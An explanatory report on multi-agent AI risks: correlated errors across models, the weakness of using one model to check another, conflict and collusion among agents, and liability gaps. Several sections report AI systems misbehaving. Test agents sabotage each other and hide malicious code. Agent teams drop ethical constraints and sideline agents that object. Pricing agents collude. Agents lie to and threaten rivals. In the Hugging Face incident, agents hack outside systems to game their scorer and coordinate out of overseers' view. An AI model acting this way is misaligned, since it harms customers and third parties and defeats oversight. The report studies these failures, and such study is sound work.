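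Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system compares the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than expected by chance. Programmers with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Later research found that using several versions could still make a system more reliable, so a second model may be useful even if its errors are not independent.

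### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

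Pairs of more accurate models agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether both models came from the same company. On HELM, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and a one standard deviation rise in either model's accuracy with about 5 points more. On Hugging Face, company mattered more than accuracy, at about 7 points compared with 1.

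Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so people who get a question wrong would also agree more often than chance. Errors in the answer key also inflate agreement, because every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. As models make fewer real errors, these false ones make up a growing share of the total.

Accurate models also agree a lot simply because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this by measuring

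similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

### More errors in common, fewer joint failures

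These studies measure how similar two models' errors are, not how often both models fail together. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 30% of invoices and both are wrong on 12%, so 40% of each model's errors are shared. Their successors are each wrong on 5% and both are wrong on 4%, so 80% of each model's errors are shared, even though the two fail together less often.

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
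|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 30% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 4% |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 9% | 0.25% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other also makes | 40% | 80% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| First model wrong, second right | 18% | 1% |

The share of errors that the models have in common has doubled, but joint failures have fallen by two thirds. Both trends can continue for a while, but two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. If either model's error rate fell to 1%, they would fail together on at most 1% of invoices, however alike they were.

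Recent data show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.20 between their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, averaged 92%, with a correlation of 0.56. If two models each have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong at a rate of p² + ρp(1 − p). With these averages, that is about 16% of pairs for two of the open models and 5% for two of the frontier models. But when one model is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong rises from about 47% to 60%.

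Better models fail together less often only if their accuracy improves enough to outweigh the growing overlap in their errors. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three frontier models were only slightly more accurate than the open ones (71% compared with 65%), but their errors were about twice as correlated. By the same formula, two frontier models would both be wrong about 21% of the time, and two open models about 19%. Safety is partly a matter of judgement, so some of these shared errors may be differences in judgement between the models and the people who labelled the data.

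For the firm with the invoices, adding the second model cuts undetected errors from 30% to 12% with the older pair, but only from 5% to 4% with the newer pair. One newer model alone is safer than both older models together. Checking may still be worthwhile, because if the average loss from an error is $1,000, catching an error in 1% of payments saves an average of $10 per payment.

The bigger danger is that the firm assumes the two models' errors are independent. With the older pair, it would expect both models to miss the same 9% of invoices, but the actual figure would be 12%. With the newer pair, it would expect 0.25% and get 4%, which is 16 times as many. A firm that set its payment limits or bought insurance on that assumption would underestimate these shared misses by a much larger factor with the better models, even though they fail less often.

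### Difficulty or monoculture

Models can share errors just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models with nothing else in common each get 2% of easy questions wrong and 38% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 20% of the time overall. If their errors were independent across all questions, both models would be wrong on 4% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 7.2%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2.

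Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the reported correlation may be of this kind. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and Kim and colleagues' study, and the new paper uses data from the same two leaderboards. It models the chance that model j gets question i right as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains after fitting this formula is a sign of monoculture.

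Like earlier studies, Jo and colleagues found strong positive correlations between models' errors when they treated all questions as equally hard. The correlations shrank substantially once they let difficulty vary, and some became slightly negative. This suggests that models from different developers could err nearly independently on equally hard questions.

However, the formula has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model gets the same questions wrong because of a shared weakness, those questions look hard, and the results don't reveal the weakness. Jo and colleagues showed this by fitting the formula to OpenAI's models alone, which then appeared almost uncorrelated. As they added other developers' models to the data, a correlation among OpenAI's models emerged. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern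 of shared errors.

Jo and colleagues leave open whether the HELM models form a monoculture, because those models may be too similar to reveal one. In the more informative Hugging Face data, the models form two clusters, which correspond more closely to the models' developers than to their accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

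Estimating difficulty with a separate group of models can avoid circularity. When Hossain and colleagues used their small open models for this, the average correlation between frontier judges barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But the open models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they may be a poor measure of what is hard for a frontier model.

The choice of baseline matters for forecasts too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation arises because the events are hard to predict. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will always be identical, even though neither is biased.

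If a firm's two models both miss a forged invoice, the firm loses the money whatever the cause, so the dispute over the cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for measuring the risk. More capable models should help if the forgery is hard for any reader to detect, but if the two models missed it because of a shared gap in their training data, better models may have the same gap.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses gaps in training data mathematically. Retraining on the same data can remove errors caused by randomness in the training process, but it does little about cases the data don't cover. If a group makes up a share p of the population, n random examples will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of 1 in 1,000, the probability is 37% with 1,000 examples and 0.7% with 5,000. More data therefore closes the gap if the new examples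 are representative, but developers who all add more of the same public text might keep the same gaps for a long time.

Comparing models with people would help separate the explanations. In the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, models struggled to count objects in pictures, a task people found easy. A statistical model fitted only to language models would class those questions as hard. A company that replaces a varied workforce of clerks with agents from several developers might find that the agents all get such questions wrong, though the clerks used to get them right.

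### How often every model fails

A firm could buy from more than two developers and use whichever answer seems best. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies the limits of this strategy. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every available model gets wrong. A system that can only choose among the models' answers can't have an accuracy above 1 − β, because it has no right answer to choose on those questions.

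Correlations between pairs of models can't determine β. In both groups below, three models are each wrong on 10 questions out of 100, and every pair is wrong together on 2.

| Questions out of 100 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Exactly one wrong | 24 | 18 |
| None wrong | 74 | 76 |

Every pair of models has a correlation of 0.11 in both groups, but the co-failure rate, β, is 2% in Group A and zero in Group B. A lower co-failure rate isn't better for every purpose. If the models decide by majority vote whether to approve each invoice, Group A makes 2 mistakes and Group B makes 6. The firm would do better with Group B only if it could tell which model to trust.

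Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen then predicted this rate from the correlations between pairs of models. Using one average correlation gave 2.1%, and using a separate correlation for every pair gave 2.3%. The prediction from the average correlation was accurate for two models but got worse as Chen added more. For all 67, the measured rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

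A small set of problems that no model can solve would produce this pattern. But the excess is only about ten problems, and mistakes in the answer key or in automatic grading could also produce it. Chen found a similar excess on hard programming problems, where 18 models all failed the same 5 out of 63, but that count is even smaller.

Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure because, with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will probably guess right. Chen found no question among 130 multiple-choice science questions that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and had a panel of five models grade the answers, there were 10 that every model answered incorrectly. Agents mostly do open-ended work, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

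Adding a model to a group never raises β, so the rate for all available models will fall or stay the same as better ones arrive. Most firms will not run 67 models on every task, though, and a firm that replaces three old models with three new ones may end up with a higher rate.

Models in small panels also make errors on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models acting as judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

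Voting can reduce accuracy if the models differ much in quality. Chen tested every possible trio from a pool of 15 models. On the harder questions, the majority answer was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models often outvoted a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, voting across three different models beat voting across three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

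### Using a second model as a check

Many companies have one model review another's work, but a reviewer is likely to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grader marked right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

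A model that judges written answers can also favor models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% compared with 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Excluding models from the judge's own developer would not remove this bias, because other developers' models can also be similar to the judge.

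*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), however, found that stronger models get worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those of other model families. This doesn't contradict the finding that strong models share more errors. A reviewer that reads a full solution may notice a faulty step even if it would have got the problem wrong itself, and a more capable reviewer is better at noticing such steps.

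A model that reviews another model's work can also damage it if it is allowed to make edits. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 revised each other's programs. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke 5 that worked, while GPT-5.5 fixed only 3 of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 that worked. Claude was the stronger programmer on these tasks, so GPT-5.5 had fewer failed programs to fix and more working ones to break. A company could avoid most of this damage by letting the reviewer raise objections but not make changes.

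The best reviewer also depends on the task. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the original model plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. The original model was slightly better than a different one at reviewing code but much worse at reviewing documents. Small, cheap models were poor at reviewing both code and documents.

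A customer may gain little by choosing a reviewer from another model family. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

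A company can therefore learn more by testing pairs on its own past cases than by comparing brands. Gorbett and colleagues calculate the share of the better model's errors that the other would expose as

1 − (rate at which both are wrong) / (error rate of the better model)

In the invoice example, this figure falls from 60% for the older pair to 20% for the newer one. The test needs more cases as models improve. If both models fail on 4% of invoices, 500 past invoices would contain about 20 joint failures, but at 0.1% they would probably contain none.

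A company that doesn't know the right answers can look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two typical models both accepted were false, but this method could prove only 2% to 11% false. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which will happen more often with models trained to avoid contradictions.

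Another option is to choose models that write differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could compress their answers together, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Models whose answers had less structure in common were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

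Adding weaker models to a panel of judges can make it more independent, but a smaller panel of frontier models can still be more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, although its effective number of independent judges was only 1.4.

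A check that uses different information can catch errors that no model would catch from the original information. If a forged invoice looks perfect, a second model that reads the same document has no more information than the first. Calling the supplier's known phone number could expose the forgery, even if the model that approved the invoice makes the call.

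## Conflict, collusion and poor group decisions among agents

Some failures occur only when agents interact, unlike shared blind spots, which can cause two models to miss the same forged invoice even if they never exchange a message. Two agents that each follow a sensible instruction may wreck each other's work, and several shop agents that each maximise profit may together overcharge every customer. Newer models are much better at ending conflicts and pooling what they know, but there is little evidence that they collude less or share scarce resources better.

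### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. At first no copy knew about the others, and at most one could succeed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

Every model soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Each of the three instructions was harmless, and the conflict could not have occurred with only one agent.

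Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to resolve the conflict. In many of the truces across models, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

The 98% figure doesn't count damage done before the truce. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force and later gave the others their access back. Anthropic concludes that its most capable models are not strictly better at resolving conflict, because they can also take forceful action sooner. If customers depended on the program, an hour-long lockout could cause harm that a later truce wouldn't undo.

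A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The three users had no say in whether to settle the matter by contest.

Each of Anthropic's groups consisted of copies of one model. In a mixed group, one older agent might keep a conflict going with two Mythos 5 agents that would otherwise have settled, because a truce needs everyone's agreement. Companies may therefore get the full benefit of the newer model only when they retire their older agents.

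Some newer models avoid conflict by hardly working together. When Anthropic had 80 agents build a computer game, those running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high acceptance rate. Sonnet 5 comes from a smaller line of models than Mythos, so size alone does not explain which models cooperate well.

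### Facts that only one agent knows

Anthropic also had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, which together showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

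Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. This was possible because the shared facts were designed to mislead. In ordinary decisions, the facts everyone knows usually support the right choice, so groups would do better than these figures suggest.

For the group to succeed, an agent has to mention what only it knows, and the others have to give that information enough weight to change their minds. Errors compound across these two steps, as they do in long tasks, so raising the success rate of each step from 60% to 92% would raise the group's from 36% to 85%.

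Anthropic found that accuracy on this test rises with a model's intelligence, so the failure should become rarer without much targeted work. But about 15% of the time, even groups of Mythos 5 agents made a wrong choice that one fully informed agent would have avoided. A company can often prevent this by giving a single agent all the facts, but not if the agents work for different firms or confidentiality rules keep their records separate.

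### The order in which agents speak

Groups can also reach different decisions from the same facts depending on who speaks first. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. All four ran the same model, but each had a different role: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator or risk manager. In one arrangement, each agent read the earlier opinions before giving its own, and the last agent decided. In the other, the four worked separately and a judge running the same model combined their views.

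| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate across all 24 speaking orders | 36.4% to 95.4% | 71.5% to 93.2% |
| Errors that later agents corrected | About 20% | Under 0.1% |
| Low-credit applicants approved by the judge | 95% | 75% |
| High-credit applicants approved by the judge | 100% | 90% |

Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make these problems worse, but their figures are mixed. The gap between the strictest and most lenient orders fell from 59 percentage points with the small model to about 22 with the large one. The small model's judge approved almost everyone, which made it useless for assessing risk, while the large model's judge distinguished between applicants.

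Agents running the large model were worse at correcting errors, and later agents almost never reversed an earlier mistake. The agents agreed almost completely, which could mean that they deferred to one another or that copies of one model reached the same view separately. But at least a fifth of applicants would have got a different answer if the same four agents had spoken in another order, which a bank would find hard to justify to them.

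These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at disagreeing with another agent. Without waiting for them, a bank can have every agent record its opinion before seeing any others, so that the order in which the agents respond can't affect those opinions. The bank then depends on a judge capable enough to weigh them.

### Teams that drop ethical constraints

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that US federal agencies had acted against, and two were software projects. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the ethical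 ones.

In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers, on the grounds that this would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On a scale from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues scored the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

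The transcripts suggest that dividing the work is part of the cause. An agent that only searches the web or projects revenue sees little of the plan's effect on borrowers. Some agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored the objections and then left those agents out. In a software task, one agent approved a colleague's method for recommending as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

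A single agent was also more likely than a team to refuse a job outright, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals from the Opus 4.1 consulting results, 78% of the ethics gap remained. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also gave teams lower marks.

The gap was much smaller for the newer Opus 4.5 on some tasks and unchanged on others. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's.

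| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Recommending news | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

In the first two tasks, the team's business advantage disappeared along with most of its ethical disadvantage, so a company would have little reason to use a team. In the news task, the team kept both, but Opus 4.5 still raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by about 0.21. An Opus 4.5 team therefore recommended less misinformation than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but more than a single Opus 4.5 agent.

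Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between agents working alone and in teams for two OpenAI models. This is not reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini teams had trouble sending emails in the right format. All these models are now old. The results show that better training of individual agents can carry over to a team, but a company would have to test the team to know whether it had.

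### Why greater skill does not end collusion

The failures described so far are at least partly mistakes, since the agents did not serve their users well. But when sellers' agents collude, each may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave them the same wholesale cost and told them to maximise their own profits. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

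Sellers that compete fiercely end up charging the same price, close to cost, so matching prices alone do not prove collusion. A shared price harms customers when it stays well above cost because each seller expects the others to retaliate if it charges less.

Suppose three agents buy an item for $10, sell it for $14 and share 90 customers a day equally. Each makes $120 a day. An agent that cuts its price by a cent wins all 90 customers and makes almost $360 that day. If the others then cut their prices to $10, it makes nothing after that. If all three instead keep their prices at $14, each makes $360 in three days and continues to earn $120 a day.

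More generally, let n be the number of sellers and δ the chance that the market continues for another round. If retaliation is certain and lasts for good, a seller does at least as well by keeping the high price when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight. A more capable agent is more likely to work this out, and will notice a rival's price cut sooner, so the rival gains less from undercutting. Greater skill can therefore make collusion easier. In real markets, new sellers or customers who can go elsewhere may keep prices down, whatever the agents prefer.

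*Draining the Energy Commons*, a 2026 paper on how agents use shared energy, cites studies in which language models reached collusive prices or divided up markets without being told to. Simpler pricing programs had already raised the same concern, so it isn't specific to one company's models.

Training can accidentally teach agents to collude, though developers can also train them not to. Vending-Bench Arena simulates competing vending-machine businesses run by agents. According to Anderson, Claude models in the simulation lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help models resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

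That is good evidence that training caused the conduct and that a developer can undo it. It does not show that Opus 4.8 would give up a profitable high price when keeping it requires no lies or threats. Anthropic also had a reason for the training it removed, since an agent that cannot resist hostile agents may lose its owner's money to them.

### Sharing scarce resources

Agents can do similar damage when they compete for something in limited supply, such as an online service that slows down if too many use it at once. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention a real case in which programs collecting training data overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites. They studied the general problem with simple games, in one of which each agent either contributes one unit to a common fund or keeps it. The fund doubles and everyone receives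 an equal share, so

an agent's payoff = 2c/n + (1 if it keeps its unit)

where n is the number of agents and c is how many of them contribute. If everyone contributes, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. But a contribution returns only 2/n to the agent that makes it, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. An agent that cares only about its own user should keep its unit, and the larger the group, the more it gains by doing so. An agent can't reason its way out of this, because its reasoning is already correct.

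Willis and colleagues had three small commercial models write strategies for such games, with instructions to act either selfishly or for the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-up had earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. Before any copying, some models' groups did substantially better than others', so a developer's choices matter. But users may leave a model that cooperates for one that doesn't.

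Some evidence suggests that sophistication makes agents worse at sharing scarce resources. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. Agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that decided by independent coin flips when there was room for fewer than about half of them, but less often when there was room for more.

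When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. If each agent instead tries to use it with a probability of one in seven, overload happens in only about 26% of rounds. However, that probability makes average demand equal to the capacity, which Johnson's learning agents did not know. Random choice may have done better partly because it had this information built in.

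Johnson used tiny models of the GPT-2 generation because he expects small devices to run models of about that size. He also briefly reports that larger commercial models did worse than smaller ones in the same game. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes similar findings from other studies. Most groups of agents in one simulation used up a renewable resource, and stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

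None of this shows how the best models of late 2026 would share a resource, and their progress in settling conflicts may also help them share. But the truce over programming languages ended a fight that was hurting every agent, whereas an agent that takes more than its share of a resource usually gains from doing so, and its user may never learn who lost as a result.

### The Hugging Face incident

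In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of them impossible, and meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

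The agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the program that scored their exercises. They believed it would check whether they had used the intended method. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

Agents took other agents' conduct into account in their reasoning. Anderson describes an agent that gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that stopped because it thought an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group.

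Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, even though they recognised that doing so was unethical and outside their task. But some agents refused, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

It is unclear how much the group caused this behaviour. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small and unrepresentative share. The 90% figure shows how agents already inclined to cheat behaved once they met, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary agent would do. An agent might also cite its peers as an excuse when it had already decided to continue.

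The incident had other likely causes. OpenAI's models had never before solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Training had also rewarded some cheating, and OpenAI was running the tests without many of its usual safeguards. In a later test, adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

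It is clearer that working as a group increased what the agents could do. They shared passwords and techniques, divided up the work, and continued projects that others had begun. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. This judgement also has limits, because the investigators had only six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made errors.

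An experiment could separate peer influence from agents' own tendency to cheat. Researchers could give identical agents an impossible task in a sealed environment and randomly assign each to see messages from peers who cheat, messages from peers who refuse to cheat, or no messages. If agents cheated equally often in all three conditions, peer influence would matter little.

Better models will not necessarily behave better in such groups. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes the behaviour began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together, a skill customers want.

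OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This training might have kept the agent that received "GO" from resuming its attack. But if it makes agents distrust each other in general, they may also reject a fair truce or ignore the one agent that has the decisive fact.

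## Missing stakes, reputation and legal recourse

An agent will lose its owner's money if it trusts strangers too readily and turn down honest deals if it trusts nobody. People face the same problem, but they rarely have to judge a stranger's character unaided. A diner hands a bank card to an unfamiliar waiter because a waiter who copied the number could lose the job and go to prison. Anthropic points out that reputation, courts and peer review change people's incentives without making anyone a better judge of the truth. Because of those incentives, people tend to discover and correct misplaced trust.

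### What each safeguard relies on

Reputation deters a seller from cheating if the seller expects to keep trading under the same name. If good reviews will bring in an extra $3,000 of profit, even a 10% chance of losing that profit makes cheating a customer out of $200 a poor bet, because the expected loss is $300. But if starting again under a new name costs only $50, including the sales lost while the name is unknown, the seller loses at most $50 and the expected loss is $5. An operator can relaunch an AI agent under a new name in minutes, whereas people find it hard to start again because they keep the same face, work history and neighbours.

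Other safeguards also depend on things that people have and agents lack.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Why it has little hold on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A name that is costly to replace | The operator can give the agent a new name |
| Memory of past dealings | The same parties meeting again and recognising each other | A reset erases the agent's memory, and other copies look just like it |
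| Licensing | A qualification that took years to earn and that a regulator can take away | Another copy has the same skills and can start at once |
| Liability | Assets that can pay for the damage | The agent owns nothing |
| Courts | Someone a judge can summon, question and bind | The agent is not a legal person, and its operator may have deleted it |

Reputation could warn buyers about agents better than it does about people. Copies of a model share weights, so the model's record with earlier customers is good evidence of what the next copy will do under similar instructions. Reputation also punishes sellers, but a copy has nothing to lose if the record gets worse. Its developer does have something to lose, and so does any deployer (the person or company that puts the agent to work) that trades under a lasting name. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, therefore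 argues that accountability has to rest on identifiable operators, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a dishonest act when

chance of punishment × amount the offender would actually lose > gain

Suppose cheating on a deal gains $1,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty. The expected loss is $5,000, so cheating is unprofitable. But if the liable party has only $5,000, a court can't collect more, so the expected loss falls to $500 and cheating becomes profitable. Raising the penalty to $5 million would make no difference. Cheating would be deterred only if the party had more than $10,000 to lose or the chance of punishment were above 20%.

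*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that research on people also finds that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In practice, certainty is low. The paper reports that in New South Wales, Australia, legal action begins within 90 days for about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person.

Agents weaken deterrence further because they can repeat an offence quickly. On the terms above, a party with $15,000 would not cheat on a single deal, since the expected loss of $1,500 exceeds the $1,000 gain. But if its agent makes 20 such deals in an afternoon and the party moves the proceeds out of reach, it gains $20,000 and can lose at most its original $15,000, however many more times it cheats.

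### Deployers that cannot pay

Since an agent owns nothing, the obvious remedy is to make its deployer liable. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed a limit on this remedy, the judgment-proof problem, in 1986. An injurer is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises Shavell's point, such an injurer will disregard any liability beyond what it owns.

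The problem affects careless deployers as well as dishonest ones. A deployer that wants to minimise its own costs chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, L is the harm an accident would do, and A is the deployer's assets. If A is smaller than L, the deployer leaves part of the harm out of its calculation.

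For example, having a person review an agent's work might cost $1,000 and cut the chance of a $50,000 accident from 10% to 4%. The review reduces the expected harm by $3,000, three times its cost. A deployer that can pay for the whole accident will buy the review. A deployer with $5,000 in assets reduces its own expected loss by only $300, so it will skip the review, as will any deployer with less than about $16,700.

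*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes the problem as particularly acute for automated legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. But a large bank that deploys an agent has plenty to lose from most accidents, so making it liable does help.

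Better models will probably make the dangerous combination of few assets and large reach more common. A business that once needed 50 employees also needed the capital to pay them, but one person with capable agents may do the same volume of work with very little capital. Accidents will be rarer if the models fail less often, but that person still may not be able to pay for the damage when one happens.

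### Liability law in 2026

Even when a deployer can pay, a victim may struggle to prove that it must. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), a collection of case studies of agents, described the lack of established legal doctrine for agents' failures as an open challenge. It mentions two kinds of claim that legal scholars think victims could bring against the developer. Under product liability, a developer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court may take away profits that the developer made unfairly at other people's expense, though this would yield little if the developer made no profit.

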